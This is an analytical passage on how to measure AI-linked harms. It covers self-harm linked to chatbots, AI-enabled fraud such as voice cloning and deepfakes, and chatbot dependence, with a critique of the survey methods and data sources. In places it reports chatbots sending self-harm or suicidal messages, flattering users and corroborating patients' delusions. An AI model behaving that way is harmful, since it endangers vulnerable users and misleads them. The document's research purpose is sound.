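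A list experiment lets people report something sensitive without saying directly that it applies to them. Researchers randomly divide the sample into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many statements are true of them, not which ones. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts is an estimate of the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies.

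Here are invented results for 1,000 people in each group, where the fifth statement is "I lost money to a fraudster in the past 12 months":

| Number of true statements | Four-statement group | Five-statement group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 |
| 1 | 300 | 290 |
| 2 | 400 | 395 |
| 3 | 160 | 172 |
| 4 | 40 | 46 |
| 5 | – | 2 |
| Average | 1.74 | 1.79 |

The difference is 0.05, so an estimated 5% lost money. However, the answers to the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. The variance of the answers is about 0.95 in the first group and 1.00 in the second, which gives:

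margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.95/1,000 + 1.00/1,000) ≈ 0.087

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −4% to 14%. If 2,000 people answered a direct question honestly, the margin of error would be one percentage point. The list experiment would need about 80 times as many interviews to match that margin. For a harm that affects 0.5% of people, a list experiment would need nearly 15 million interviews to reach a margin of 0.1 points, compared with 19,100 for a direct question.

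Choosing statements whose answers vary less would help, but not nearly enough for a harm this rare. Careless answers also distort the estimate. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on the shorter list and 2.5 on the longer one. If 3% of respondents did this, they would add about 1.5 percentage points to the estimate, three times the true rate of such a harm. List experiments are therefore better suited to testing whether people are hiding something common than to counting rare harms.

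In the network scale-up method, respondents instead say how many people they know who have had a certain experience. Researchers divide the total by the number of people the respondents know altogether. To estimate that number, they also ask how many people respondents know in groups of known size. If 1% of adults are nurses and the average respondent knows three nurses, the average respondent knows about 300 adults. If 2,000 such respondents reported 1,500 fraud victims in total, the estimated rate would be 1,500 out of 600,000, or 0.25%.

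The advantage of a scale-up study is that a small sample provides information about many people, including some who have died. In the survey by Anestis and colleagues, 34.4% of respondents had personally known someone who died by suicide with a gun. To turn answers like these into a rate, a scale-up study would have to ask how many such people each respondent had known and within what period the deaths occurred.

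The method only works if people know what has happened to their acquaintances. If friends hear of only half of all fraud losses, the estimate will be half the true figure. Friends are even less likely to know whether a chatbot was involved. Kleck and Gertz found that 85% of the defensive gun uses in their survey involved the person who answered the phone, although most households have more than one adult. They suspected that respondents did not want to inform on relatives or did not know about their gun uses.

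People with few acquaintances are also harder to count. Someone who knows 60 people will come up in a fifth as many answers as someone who knows 300. If dependent chatbot users have withdrawn from their friends, the method will undercount them unless researchers can measure how isolated they are.

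## How often is self-harm linked to chatbots?

Surveys have measured how many young people turn to chatbots when distressed, and how many remember receiving messages about self-harm from one. These figures don't measure how many people hurt themselves. Psychiatric records come closer to measuring that, because clinicians describe what happened to the patient, but they include only what staff heard about and recorded. When a person has died, someone else has to reconstruct what they did.

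### Young people who ask chatbots for advice

RAND, an American research organisation, has twice asked 12-to-21-year-olds whether they had ever used AI for advice when they felt bad. Both samples came from panels that recruit households at random. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports the first survey, and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports the second.

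| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
| Respondents | 1,058 of 2,125 contacted | 1,009 of 1,727 contacted |
| Feelings named in the question | Sad, angry or nervous | Sad, angry, nervous or stressed |
| Ever sought advice | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| At least monthly, as a share of those who had | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| At least monthly, as a share of everyone | 8.6% | 8.2% |
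| Found the advice somewhat or very helpful | 92.7% | 91.7% |

The share who had ever sought advice rose by 6.1 points, or almost half, in about nine months. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, since the confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 points with a design effect of 1.5. Differences in wording between the two questions may explain part of it, because someone who had asked a chatbot about exam stress could have answered no to the first and yes to the second.

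The share of all young people who seek advice at least monthly did not rise. The growth came from people who ask less often, so if the danger is mainly in long, repeated conversations, the group at risk may be no larger than before. Most of the new users appear to be under 18. The published share for ages 18 to 21 rose from 22.2% to 24.1%, which implies that the share among 12-to-17-year-olds rose from about 8% to about 16%. This age split is rough because the first survey included only 147 people aged 18 or over.

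These surveys measured exposure, and neither asked what happened to people after they took the advice. A high rating for helpfulness is not evidence of safety, since a teenager who asks how to hide an injury from her parents might also find the answer very helpful. RAND cautions in *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) that the ratings may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter their users.

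The samples would have been too small to measure self-harm anyway. Only 184 people in the second survey had sought advice from a chatbot. If 1% of such users had injured themselves after a bad response, the survey would have included about two of them.

Young people who seek advice from chatbots also differ from young people in general. Among respondents who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months, 27.7% had used a chatbot for advice. A group with more mental health problems will have more self-harm even if chatbots have no effect.

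Evidence on adults is weaker. The policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* cites surveys in which about 24% of American, 37% of British and 28% of Australian adults had used AI in this way, but adds that robust epidemiological data are not yet available.

### Teenagers who report harmful messages

The Florida Atlantic survey asked about harm more directly. Sameer Hinduja of Florida Atlantic University and Justin Patchin of the University of Wisconsin–Eau Claire asked 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of bad experience with chatbots. In their best-known result, 47.1% reported at least one.

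The university's press release describes that figure in one place as nearly half of chatbot users and in another as nearly half of the teenagers surveyed. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, treats it as a share of users. That is more likely to be right, because the questions are about what a chatbot did and only 60.2% of the sample had ever used one. If so, 28% of all the teenagers surveyed have had one of the 13 experiences.

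The list mixes serious harms with milder ones. The most common item, at 32.3%, was a chatbot asking for personal information in a way that made the teenager uncomfortable. Fewer teenagers reported messages about self-harm (14.7%) or suicidal messages (13.0%). If these are shares of users, about 270 respondents reported suicidal messages, which would correspond to 1.6 million of the roughly 21 million Americans of that age. If they are shares of everyone surveyed, the national figure for suicidal messages would be 2.7 million.

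It is less clear what the teenagers were reporting. Florida Atlantic University describes chatbots that "encouraged" self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The journal abstract, as reprinted by Neuroscience News, lists "promotion of self-harm or violence" among the survey's topics, but its results describe teenagers as "exposed to" self-harm and suicidal messages. Exposure is much broader than encouragement. It could include a role-play character who threatens to kill himself, or even a chatbot that responds to a sad message by asking whether the user is thinking about suicide. The results also give no time period, so they can't be converted into an annual rate.

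Recruitment also matters, but the abstract describes only an anonymous online survey of a nationally representative sample, without explaining how the researchers found the teenagers. In their earlier work, they used quotas and email. For a 2023 survey on cyberbullying, Hinduja and Patchin (2025) hired a marketing research firm to send invitations, and 15% of those who met the criteria for age, race, gender and region completed the questionnaire. *The role of hope in bullying and cyberbullying prevention* used a 2019 survey that recruited children through emails to their parents, also with quotas and a response rate of about 15%. If the chatbot survey recruited teenagers the same way, it has the weaknesses of an opt-in panel.

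### A real difference or insincere answers?

Thirteen-year-olds, boys, heterosexual teenagers and white teenagers reported most types of bad experience more often than other teenagers did. Hinduja and Patchin considered the result for heterosexual teenagers counterintuitive because earlier research had found that LGBTQ+ youth face more risk online.

Some of these differences are plausibly real. Boys in the survey were more likely to use chatbots, and more likely to use them for friendship, emotional support and romance. They may also do more role-play, in which violent or sexual themes come up. Younger children may be more easily persuaded, or may remember a chatbot's reply as encouragement when an older teenager would dismiss it.

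Chatbots can produce such messages. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the evidence, describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old who was struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time. But testers choose their prompts to find failures, so their failure rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary teenagers see such replies. The review also reports that chatbots have become much better at handling explicit statements about suicide.

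The Florida results are hard to reconcile with RAND's. In the second RAND survey, girls and young women had about twice the odds of boys and young men of seeking mental health advice from a chatbot, and 15-to-17-year-olds had nearly three times the odds of 12-to-14-year-olds. In the Florida survey, Hinduja and Patchin found that boys were more likely than girls to seek emotional support and that overall use did not differ meaningfully by age. They also found that 49.2% of users had turned to a chatbot for emotional or mental health support, which is about 30% of all 13-to-17-year-olds. The equivalent share in the RAND survey is about 16%.

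The two surveys asked different questions, and teenagers who seek advice are not necessarily the ones who receive dangerous messages. Still, where the two conflict, RAND's is more trustworthy because its sample was random. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, which observed what young people typed to chatbots, also found that they relatively rarely sought support for mental health or behavioural problems, although its sample was not representative.

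A small group of bogus respondents could have greatly affected the results for the most serious items. Suppose 8% of the chatbot users in the Florida survey said yes to everything. About the same share said yes to most questions in Pew's 2023 opt-in sample. The remaining Florida users would then have the rates in the last column.

| Experience | Reported | Among the other 92% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 13 | 47.1% | 42.5% |
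| Uncomfortable request for personal information | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| Messages about self-harm | 14.7% | 7.3% |
| Suicidal messages | 13.0% | 5.4% |

The headline figure would hardly change, but the rate for suicidal messages would fall by more than half. If these respondents were also more likely to be boys, or to give their age as 13, they would create differences by sex and age that do not exist among teenagers who answered honestly.

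They might even explain the result for sexual orientation. "13", "male", "heterosexual" and "white" often come first in a list of answers, and careless respondents tend to pick the first answer. But in Hinduja and Patchin's cyberbullying questions, the first answer is "never". If the chatbot questions had the same format, someone who always picked the first answer would have reported no harm.

The same research centre has obtained high figures for other harms. According to ASIS International's *Fast Facts*, the centre's 2025 research found that more than 30% of American teenagers had experienced cyberbullying in the past 30 days. In the CDC's 2021 school survey, which Hinduja and Patchin cite, about 16% of high school students said they had experienced it in the past year. The definitions and survey years differ, and cyberbullying may have increased, but a shorter period would normally give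 a lower figure.

Insincere answers therefore probably explain a good part of the 13.0%, and perhaps most of the pattern by age and sex. The researchers could test this with their existing data by counting how many of the teenagers who reported suicidal messages also said yes to nearly all of the other 12 items. If most did, and excluding them removed the excess among 13-year-olds, that excess would probably not be real. If most reported only one or two related experiences, their answers would be much more credible.

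That test isn't conclusive, because a teenager who spends hours with a badly designed companion chatbot might truthfully report many of the 13 experiences. A new survey could give a clearer answer by including trap questions, recruiting at random, and asking everyone who reports a suicidal message to describe it or paste it from the chat history.

### What psychiatrists write down

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, leads a group that has looked for chatbot-linked harm in the records of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services. These services treat inpatients, outpatients and emergencies in a population of about 1.4 million. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that their staff treated nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025 and wrote more than ten million notes about them. The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot",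 "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings.

Aarhus University's *New research* describes 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse. The most common problems involved delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and some patients also showed signs of worsened mania. The 38 cover all of these problems, so fewer than 38 patients had suicidal thoughts or self-harmed. Other patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

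Thirty-eight out of 54,000 is 0.07%. This isn't comparable to OpenAI's weekly figure for users with possible psychosis or mania, which is also 0.07%, because one is a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years and the other is a share of ChatGPT users in a week. The 0.07% is also a poor estimate of how many of these patients were harmed, and Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg".

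A harm appears in the notes only if the patient or a relative mentions the chatbot, or a clinician asks about it, and someone then decides to record it. Clinicians don't routinely ask, and patients often don't mention chatbot use themselves. In the second RAND survey, 63.3% of the young people who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. If only 16.4% of harmful use in Denmark had come to light, the 38 patients would represent more than 230. The true number could be higher, since patients who tell a parent may not tell a doctor, or lower, since a crisis often reveals what someone has kept quiet.

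Some patients admit using a chatbot but leave out what they discuss with it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, treats this as missing clinical evidence, because the content may reinforce a delusion. The Danish search would find a note that a patient "uses ChatGPT a lot", but the researchers could not tell from it whether the conversations had harmed the patient. The search terms would also miss a note that mentioned only "AI" or another product.

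Records can also overstate a chatbot's role. A clinician may blame a chatbot for a relapse that was already under way, and Østergaard's group stresses that its study does not establish causation. Entries describing potentially harmful use became more frequent over the period, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff.

The Danish method has one advantage over a survey. Someone with delusions may sincerely tell an interviewer that the chatbot has helped a great deal, while a psychiatrist can see that the patient is getting worse.

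Health services could reduce the undercount by asking every patient the same questions about chatbot use. They would also know how many patients they had asked, which they need to calculate a rate. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, recommends asking which chatbots a patient uses, why, how often, and with what effect on work and relationships. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (2026) organises the assessment around the patient's reasons for using AI, attachment to it, grasp of reality, risk and daily functioning.

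Few clinics have published such data. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, notes that even basic estimates of how many patients use chatbots for their mental health are largely absent. Even complete clinic records would omit people who never seek treatment.

### Suicidal thoughts and non-fatal injuries

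Neither OpenAI's figure (0.15% of weekly users) nor the Florida survey's (13.0%) measures how many people had suicidal thoughts that were caused or worsened by a chatbot.

Research on chatbot use and mental health has not established how often self-harm is linked to chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies associate generative AI use with suicidality among adolescents, as well as with depression, anxiety and other problems. Most of these studies survey people only once, so they can't show whether the distress or the chatbot use came first.

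Non-fatal self-harm is even less well measured, and there is no credible estimate of how many people injure themselves each year in connection with a chatbot. Incident databases contain a handful of cases, and the Danish study had too few patients with any one problem to give a useful rate. The RAND surveys did not ask about injuries, and the Florida results cover what a chatbot wrote but not what the teenager did next.

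Large health surveys could be used to estimate how often self-harm is linked to chatbots. The CDC's Youth Risk Behavior Survey of American high school students, the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health and England's Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey all ask about suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. In the 2023 Youth Risk Behavior Survey, 20.4% of students had considered attempting suicide and 9.5% reported an attempt. Adding a question about general chatbot use would show whether such rates differ between users and non-users. To count chatbot-linked harm, the survey would have to ask those who reported an attempt whether a chatbot had played any part in it.

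If a survey of 20,000 students did this, about 1,900 would report an attempt at the 2023 rate. If 5% of them connected it with a chatbot, that would be 95 cases, or about 0.5% of all students surveyed, with a margin of error of roughly 0.1 percentage points. A sample of 1,000 would include about five cases.

Asking the chatbot question only of students who have reported an attempt prevents many honest mistakes, because students with no attempt to report skip it. Students who say yes to everything would still be asked, so the survey would also need trap questions and follow-ups.

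### Deaths

Officials investigate most suicides, and researchers can search the records much as the Danish group searched its notes. In England and Wales, a coroner holds an inquest into a suspected suicide and can obtain evidence from relatives, doctors and the police, sometimes including the contents of a phone. In the United States, a coroner or medical examiner investigates, depending on the place.

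The CDC's National Violent Death Reporting System combines coroners' and medical examiners' findings with death certificates and police reports. Trained staff code the circumstances of each death, such as a recent argument or a known mental illness, and write a short account of what happened. Researchers could search these accounts for the names of chatbots, or the CDC could add a code for chatbot use.

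The UK's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health identifies people who died by suicide after recent contact with mental health services and sends a questionnaire to the clinicians who treated them. This provides clinical detail that a coroner might not collect, but it leaves out most people who die by suicide, because they had no recent contact with those services. It also depends on what clinicians know, and the RAND survey suggests that they often don't know about chatbots.

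Any of these systems would need a narrow case definition. About half of American adults use chatbots, so a box marked "used a chatbot" would cover thousands of suicides a year by people who had only asked a chatbot for recipes or help with a letter. A more useful record would show whether the person had discussed suicide with a chatbot, how recently, and what the chatbot replied.

It would also need a separate "not examined" option. If investigators examine the phone in one death out of ten and leave the box blank for the other nine, a researcher might wrongly read the blanks as evidence that no chatbot was involved.

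A country could thoroughly investigate a random sample of deaths instead of waiting for every investigator to look for chatbot use. Suppose it has 6,000 suicides a year, and investigators examine the devices and accounts of 600 of those people, chosen at random. If 12 of them had discussed suicide with a chatbot in their last month, the national estimate would be 120 deaths, with a confidence interval from roughly 55 to 185. This would be far more informative than a collection of news stories, although locked phones and deleted chats would still hide some cases.

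Interviews with relatives can add information that isn't on the devices. In a psychological autopsy, researchers conduct structured interviews with family members and friends about the person's health, relationships and behaviour before death. They often conduct matching interviews about people who are alive or who died of other causes, to see which features are more common before a suicide. Biased memory could distort this comparison for chatbots. Parents who have read about lawsuits against AI companies may also search a dead child's phone for conversations that the parents of a living child have no reason to look for. Researchers would have to examine the chat histories of both groups in the same way.

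The evidence on deaths so far consists of individual cases, including suicides in incident databases, four deaths among the 185 reports to the Human Line Project, and lawsuits. Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) mentions seven suits alleging that ChatGPT drove users to delusions and suicide. The same death can appear in all three sources, so adding their totals would count some people more than once.

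## How often is AI used in fraud against the public?

Fraud is easier to count than suicidal thoughts because victims usually know that they have lost money, and a bank statement can confirm how much. But they may not know whether the scammer used AI. A woman who sends $5,000 to a caller who sounds like her grandson can't tell whether the caller cloned his voice with software or was a good mimic, or whether a chatbot wrote the script.

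Whether someone was defrauded, whether they believe the offender used AI, and whether the offender did use it are separate things to measure. Suppose 1,000 people lose money to fraud, and offenders used an AI-generated voice or video on 300 of them. Of those 300, 90 suspect AI, and 70 of the other 700 wrongly suspect it too. A survey would put the AI share at 16% instead of 30%, and 70 of its 160 cases would be mistakes. If news coverage then doubled the share of people in each group who suspect AI, the count would rise to 320 without any change in what offenders did.

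Victims of impostors today are likely to suspect AI in some cases where it wasn't used, because impostors deceived many people without it. In 2017, before voice cloning was widely available, about 155,000 Americans gave money to someone posing as a relative, friend, carer or romantic interest, according to *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey* (Langton, Krebs and colleagues, 2023).

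The measured rate of AI fraud also depends on what counts as "use". In a case study of cyberattacks on large financial firms, Mengesha and colleagues count any use of AI by the attacker, and on that basis assume that nearly all sophisticated attacks involve it. If most fraudsters come to use chatbots for spelling or translation, a definition this broad would make the rate of AI fraud almost the same as the rate of all fraud. It would be more informative to count only cases in which the victim saw or heard fabricated media.

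### Two surveys of the same year

Even the total amount of fraud is uncertain. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021), from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics, reports that 1.25% of people aged 18 or over, about 3.0 million, said they had been victims of personal financial fraud in the previous 12 months. *Mass-Market Consumer Fraud in the United States* (Anderson, 2019) reports that a survey run the same year by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, put the number of victims at 40.0 million, or 15.9% of adults.

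| | Bureau of Justice Statistics | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 66,229, in person or by phone, within the national crime survey | 3,717, by phone |
| Questions | Broad screening questions on 7 types of fraud | Detailed questions on 19 types, plus 2 general ones |
| Investment fraud | Included | Excluded |
| Bills for things never ordered | Excluded | Included |
| Paid a false debt | 0.12% | 1.4% (government debts and court cases only) |
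| Any fraud | 1.25% | 15.9% |

The Bureau had expected about 12%. It commissioned Langton and colleagues at the research institute RTI International to find out why its figure was so low.

The gap between the FTC's and the Bureau's estimates is too large to be due to chance, since the FTC's margin of error is only about 1.2 percentage points. The interview method does not explain it either, because the Bureau's phone interviews gave 1.31% and its face-to-face interviews 1.17%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Differences in who agreed to take part could explain the whole gap only if victims were about 15 times as likely as other people to answer the FTC's survey.

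Definitions explain much more of the difference. The FTC counted people as victims of weight-loss fraud if they used a product that promised easy results and then lost less than half the weight they expected. That category alone has 6.5 million victims, more than twice the Bureau's total for all fraud. The FTC also counted people who bought a work-at-home scheme and never worked at it. Anderson defends this by arguing that some buyers see the scheme is worthless as soon as the materials arrive.

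The Bureau tried to exclude disappointments that weren't fraud. In about 340 test interviews, Langton and colleagues found that some people reported legitimate investments that had lost money, or fast food that didn't look like its picture. The team reworded the questions until such errors became less common. That should have reduced false positives, but the stricter wording may also have discouraged some real victims from reporting fraud.

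Different definitions can't explain the whole gap between the two surveys. Both counted only victims who had paid. The FTC's survey implies that 3.4 million people paid a false debt to the government or in a court case, but the Bureau's figure for false debts is about 297,000, even though it also covers medical bills and credit cards. Lohr's *Fighting Fraud with Statistics* cites the Bureau's estimate of 94,960 for unpaid-tax scams alone.

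The Bureau's follow-up questions explain little of the gap either. Counting everyone who said yes to an opening question would raise its total only to 1.60%, while the strictest definition lowers it to 0.78%. Most of the gap must therefore arise earlier, when people first decide whether a question applies to them. Someone who paid a useless credit-repair firm may not think of it when asked about products and services in general, but will recognise it in the FTC's specific question. But each extra question also gives people another chance to say yes by mistake. If 0.5% of people wrongly said yes to each of the FTC's 21 types, and these errors were independent, about 10% of the population would be wrongly counted as victims.

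The Bureau's survey is the better starting point for criminal fraud, although its total is probably too low. Its answers imply that about 58,000 victims complained to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2017, but the centre received about 231,000 comparable complaints. Repeat complaints and failed scams explain some, but perhaps not all, of the difference.

In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which interviews people at home, the fraud rate depends heavily on whether identity theft is counted. Langton and colleagues give the 2017 rate as 6.4%, or 1.5% without cases that the Bureau would class as identity theft, such as the misuse of a stolen card number. Both percentages seem too low, because the calculation divides by 59 million people, roughly the whole population including children. Dividing the 909,000 victims who remain after excluding identity theft by the adult population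 gives nearly 2%.

### How many victims does one complaint represent?

Most victims never contact an official body. In the 2017 results, about 14% had told the police, 31% their bank or payment provider, and 42% a company's customer service department (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2021). Langton and colleagues calculate that 21% told either the police or a consumer organisation.

The FTC's surveys give a much lower figure. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) found that only 4.8% of victims complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. At that rate, each complaint represents about 21 victims. Victims complained to someone beyond family and friends in about 45% of instances. The gap between 21% and 4.8% probably reflects the definitions again, since few people would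 report a diet pill that didn't work to the police.

No single multiplier converts complaints into victims for every type of fraud. In a group of American cases against mass-marketing scams, as few as one victim in 2,500 had complained to the FTC when the average loss was $40 to $90. When losses were much larger, the rate was closer to one in ten. Complaint counts can also change without any change in the amount of fraud. After the FTC redesigned its complaint website, completed online complaints rose by 28% in a month, although no more people were visiting the site.

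### The FBI's first figures on AI

The FBI's complaint centre first reported separately on AI in its figures for 2025. According to a summary by Mengesha and colleagues, the centre received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud, of which about 4,400 (6%) referred to AI. Reported losses in those 4,400 complaints came to $632 million, or 7% of all reported investment losses. Across all types of fraud, reported losses connected with AI were $893 million. Only about $5 million of this came from "distress scams", in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble.

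These are official figures, but they count what people wrote in their complaints. Victims who didn't notice a fake are missing, and those who wrongly suspected one are included. Estimating how many people the 4,400 complaints represent adds further uncertainty:

| Assumed share who complain | Basis | Implied victims |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Told the police or a consumer organisation (Langton and colleagues) | 21,000 |
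| 10% | Approximate rate for scams with large losses | 44,000 |
| 4.8% | Told a government agency or the Better Business Bureau (Anderson) | 92,000 |
| 1.9% | Told the FBI's centre (Langton and colleagues) | 232,000 |

The last row matches the source of the complaints best, but it covers all fraud in 2017, most of which involved small sums. The 4,400 people lost an average of about $144,000 each, and someone who loses that much is far more likely to contact the FBI. So the true number of people who lost money and blamed AI is probably well below 232,000.

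Mengesha and colleagues arrive at a much higher figure of 1.24 million victims of deepfake scams in 2025. They start with about 62,000 complaints of "pig butchering", in which offenders gain a victim's trust, often over weeks, and then steer them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. They then multiply by 20 to account for unreported cases. This counts every such scam as a deepfake scam because the FBI associates the method with synthetic media, although Mengesha and colleagues say they cannot tell how many of the complaints involved deepfakes. It also applies a complaint rate from consumer frauds involving small sums to scams that cause life-changing losses. If unreported victims lost as much as those who complained, total losses would be about $146 billion a year.

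### Figures from security companies

Companies that sell protection against fraud publish more dramatic numbers. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1,300% increase in deepfake fraud attempts in contact centres between 2024 and 2025. Contact centres answer calls for businesses, so most of these attempts were probably aimed at companies' systems and staff. The same percentage could describe a rise from 10 attempts to 140 or from 10,000 to 140,000, and a better detector would increase the count even if offenders made no more calls.

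Technology companies' surveys need similar caution. In a 2016 survey for Microsoft, 21% of 1,000 online respondents counted as victims of tech support scams, in which a stranger claims that the victim's computer has a virus. Applied to all American adults, that share would be about 50 million people. The FTC's survey found that 2.0% had paid for a fraudulent repair of this kind in the past year. Langton and colleagues note that many outside sources count attempted fraud as well as fraud that cost the victim money.

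In an online sample surveyed by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, 67% had received a fraudulent offer, 6.8% had responded to one, and about 2% had lost money to fraud. A headline that "two thirds of people have experienced online fraud" would be true only if "experienced" included receiving an offer.

Asking about other people inflates the result further. Suppose one adult in 1,000 has received a call from a cloned voice, and everyone has 100 acquaintances who would tell them about such a call. About 10% of people could then truthfully answer yes to "Have you or someone you know experienced an AI voice scam?"

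### Is AI fraud becoming more common?

Researchers can't tell whether a type of fraud is becoming more dangerous or merely more frequent without knowing how many attempts offenders make. Mengesha and colleagues could not find this number for deepfake investment scams, because offenders don't publish their activity and people who ignore a fake advert rarely report it. Complaints of investment fraud rose about 1.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, but the number of attempts probably rose too, so Mengesha and colleagues leave the trend unclassified. They suspect that attempts grew faster than losses and that people are getting better at spotting fakes, but this is a guess, since the evidence on attempts comes from the security industry's detection figures.

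An earlier version of the case study classified the same scams as escalating. It divided harm by the number of American adults who could be reached online or by phone, about 249 million. This number barely changes from year to year, so any increase in harm became an increase in harm per person exposed.

Their classification of voice-clone fraud as escalating has the same weakness. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 11 in 2022 and 2023 to 101 in 2024 and 2025, while the number of adults with a phone stayed at about 257 million. Losses from all impostor scams reported to the FTC grew by only 9% between 2023 and 2024. Much of the rise in entries could therefore be due to press interest, especially as distress scams account for less than 1% of the AI-related losses that the FBI recorded for 2025.

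The number of phone owners is a poor denominator because it doesn't account for changes in how many calls offenders make. Suppose offenders make 1 million calls with cloned voices in one year and defraud 1,000 people, then make 20 million the next year and defraud 10,000. The rate per phone owner rises tenfold, but the chance that a call succeeds falls by half. The rate per phone owner matters for the total damage, while the success rate shows whether people are getting better at resisting the calls. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that phone ownership is a weak denominator and argue that even a crude estimate of how many people were targeted would be more useful.

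### A survey that starts with the fraud

A better survey would first establish that a fraud took place, without mentioning AI. Interviewers would ask about specific situations in the past 12 months, how much the person paid, what the offender promised and whether the money came back. Langton and colleagues recommend experiments on question wording. A survey could randomly give half its sample the Bureau's broad questions and the other half detailed ones like the FTC's, then ask everyone who said yes to describe what happened. The descriptions would show how many of the extra cases reported under the detailed questions were real frauds that the broad questions had missed.

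The interviewer would next ask victims what they saw and heard. Did the caller sound like someone they knew? Did the voice answer unexpected questions, or could it have been a recording? Was there a live video call, or an advert in which a celebrity recommended an investment? After that, the interviewer would ask whether the victim thought AI was involved, and why. Recording these answers separately would let researchers see whether suspicion of AI was rising faster than reports of the features that prompted it.

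Finally, researchers would ask a random subsample of victims for any voicemails, videos, adverts or messages they had kept. Specialists would examine this material without knowing what the victims believed. The researchers would mix in examples known to be genuine or synthetic to measure the specialists' errors. A survey of 20,000 adults would include about 250 victims if the fraud rate were 1.25%. If 100 of them had usable material and the specialists judged it to be AI-generated in 30 cases, the share would be 30%, with a confidence interval from 21% to 39%.

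Detection errors would distort this estimate less than they would in a survey that asked every adult about AI fraud. If the specialists had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the corrected share would be 25%, or about 0.3% of all adults. If their specificity were 85%, it would be 20%, or 0.25% of all adults. The estimate stays in the same range because the specialists examine only confirmed frauds, where fakes are fairly common, and so can't misclassify any of the other 19,750 people as victims.

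The harder problem is that victims can only hand over what they kept. They may still have voice notes and adverts, but few people record live phone calls, so cloned voices would be underrepresented. Researchers should report results separately for each channel instead of applying the 30% to every fraud. They could also ask a random panel to log suspicious calls and forward suspicious messages for a month to get a rough count of attempts, including failed ones.

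Surveys of victims cannot show whether an offender used AI to choose targets, translate a script or write a message that a person could have written. Seized computers and AI companies' account records sometimes can, but they cover only offenders who were caught or who used a company that checked its accounts for fraud. Surveys also miss people who never realise they were deceived, such as someone who gave $50 to a fake charity after watching an invented appeal and still believes the money helped.

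## How many people are dependent on chatbots?

To count the people who are dependent on chatbots, researchers have to decide which behaviour shows dependence and how much of it is enough, and they have not agreed.

Researchers use "dependency" and similar words for at least five things: heavy use, emotional attachment, loss of control, distress when the chatbot is unavailable (withdrawal) and damage to daily life. A person can have one without the others. A programmer may use a chatbot all day at work and forget about it at weekends. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) describes a 50-year-old man who spent only about two hours a day with ChatGPT, role-playing with five virtual lovers based on an idol he admired, but whose sleep and work suffered. A survey that measured dependency by hours of use would count the programmer as dependent but not this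 man.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that they covered three subjects, which were compulsive use, over-reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. The questionnaires often didn't measure what the study was about. Of the six studies that examined emotional dependence, four used questions about compulsive use and only one used questions about emotional dependence. One scale combined answers about ChatGPT being "like an intimate friend" and about preferring it for finding information into a single score. Another study borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

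Researchers can also interpret the same scale differently. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* uses an eight-item scale to explore patterns such as compulsively consulting AI. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* uses the same scale but treats the scores as a measure of how much people rely on chatbots, and says they are not evidence of addiction.

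### Is it a disorder?

Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists chatbot addiction. The American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more research. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, argue against the idea of a "ChatGPT addiction". They say an addiction requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, which research on chatbots has not produced. They also object that the existing scales follow the criteria for substance addiction. Vasiliu warns that this is circular, because a questionnaire built from the symptoms of addiction may classify any keen interest as "addiction". Someone who loves novels,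 for example, might think about them at work, read to forget their troubles and fail to cut down on late-night reading.

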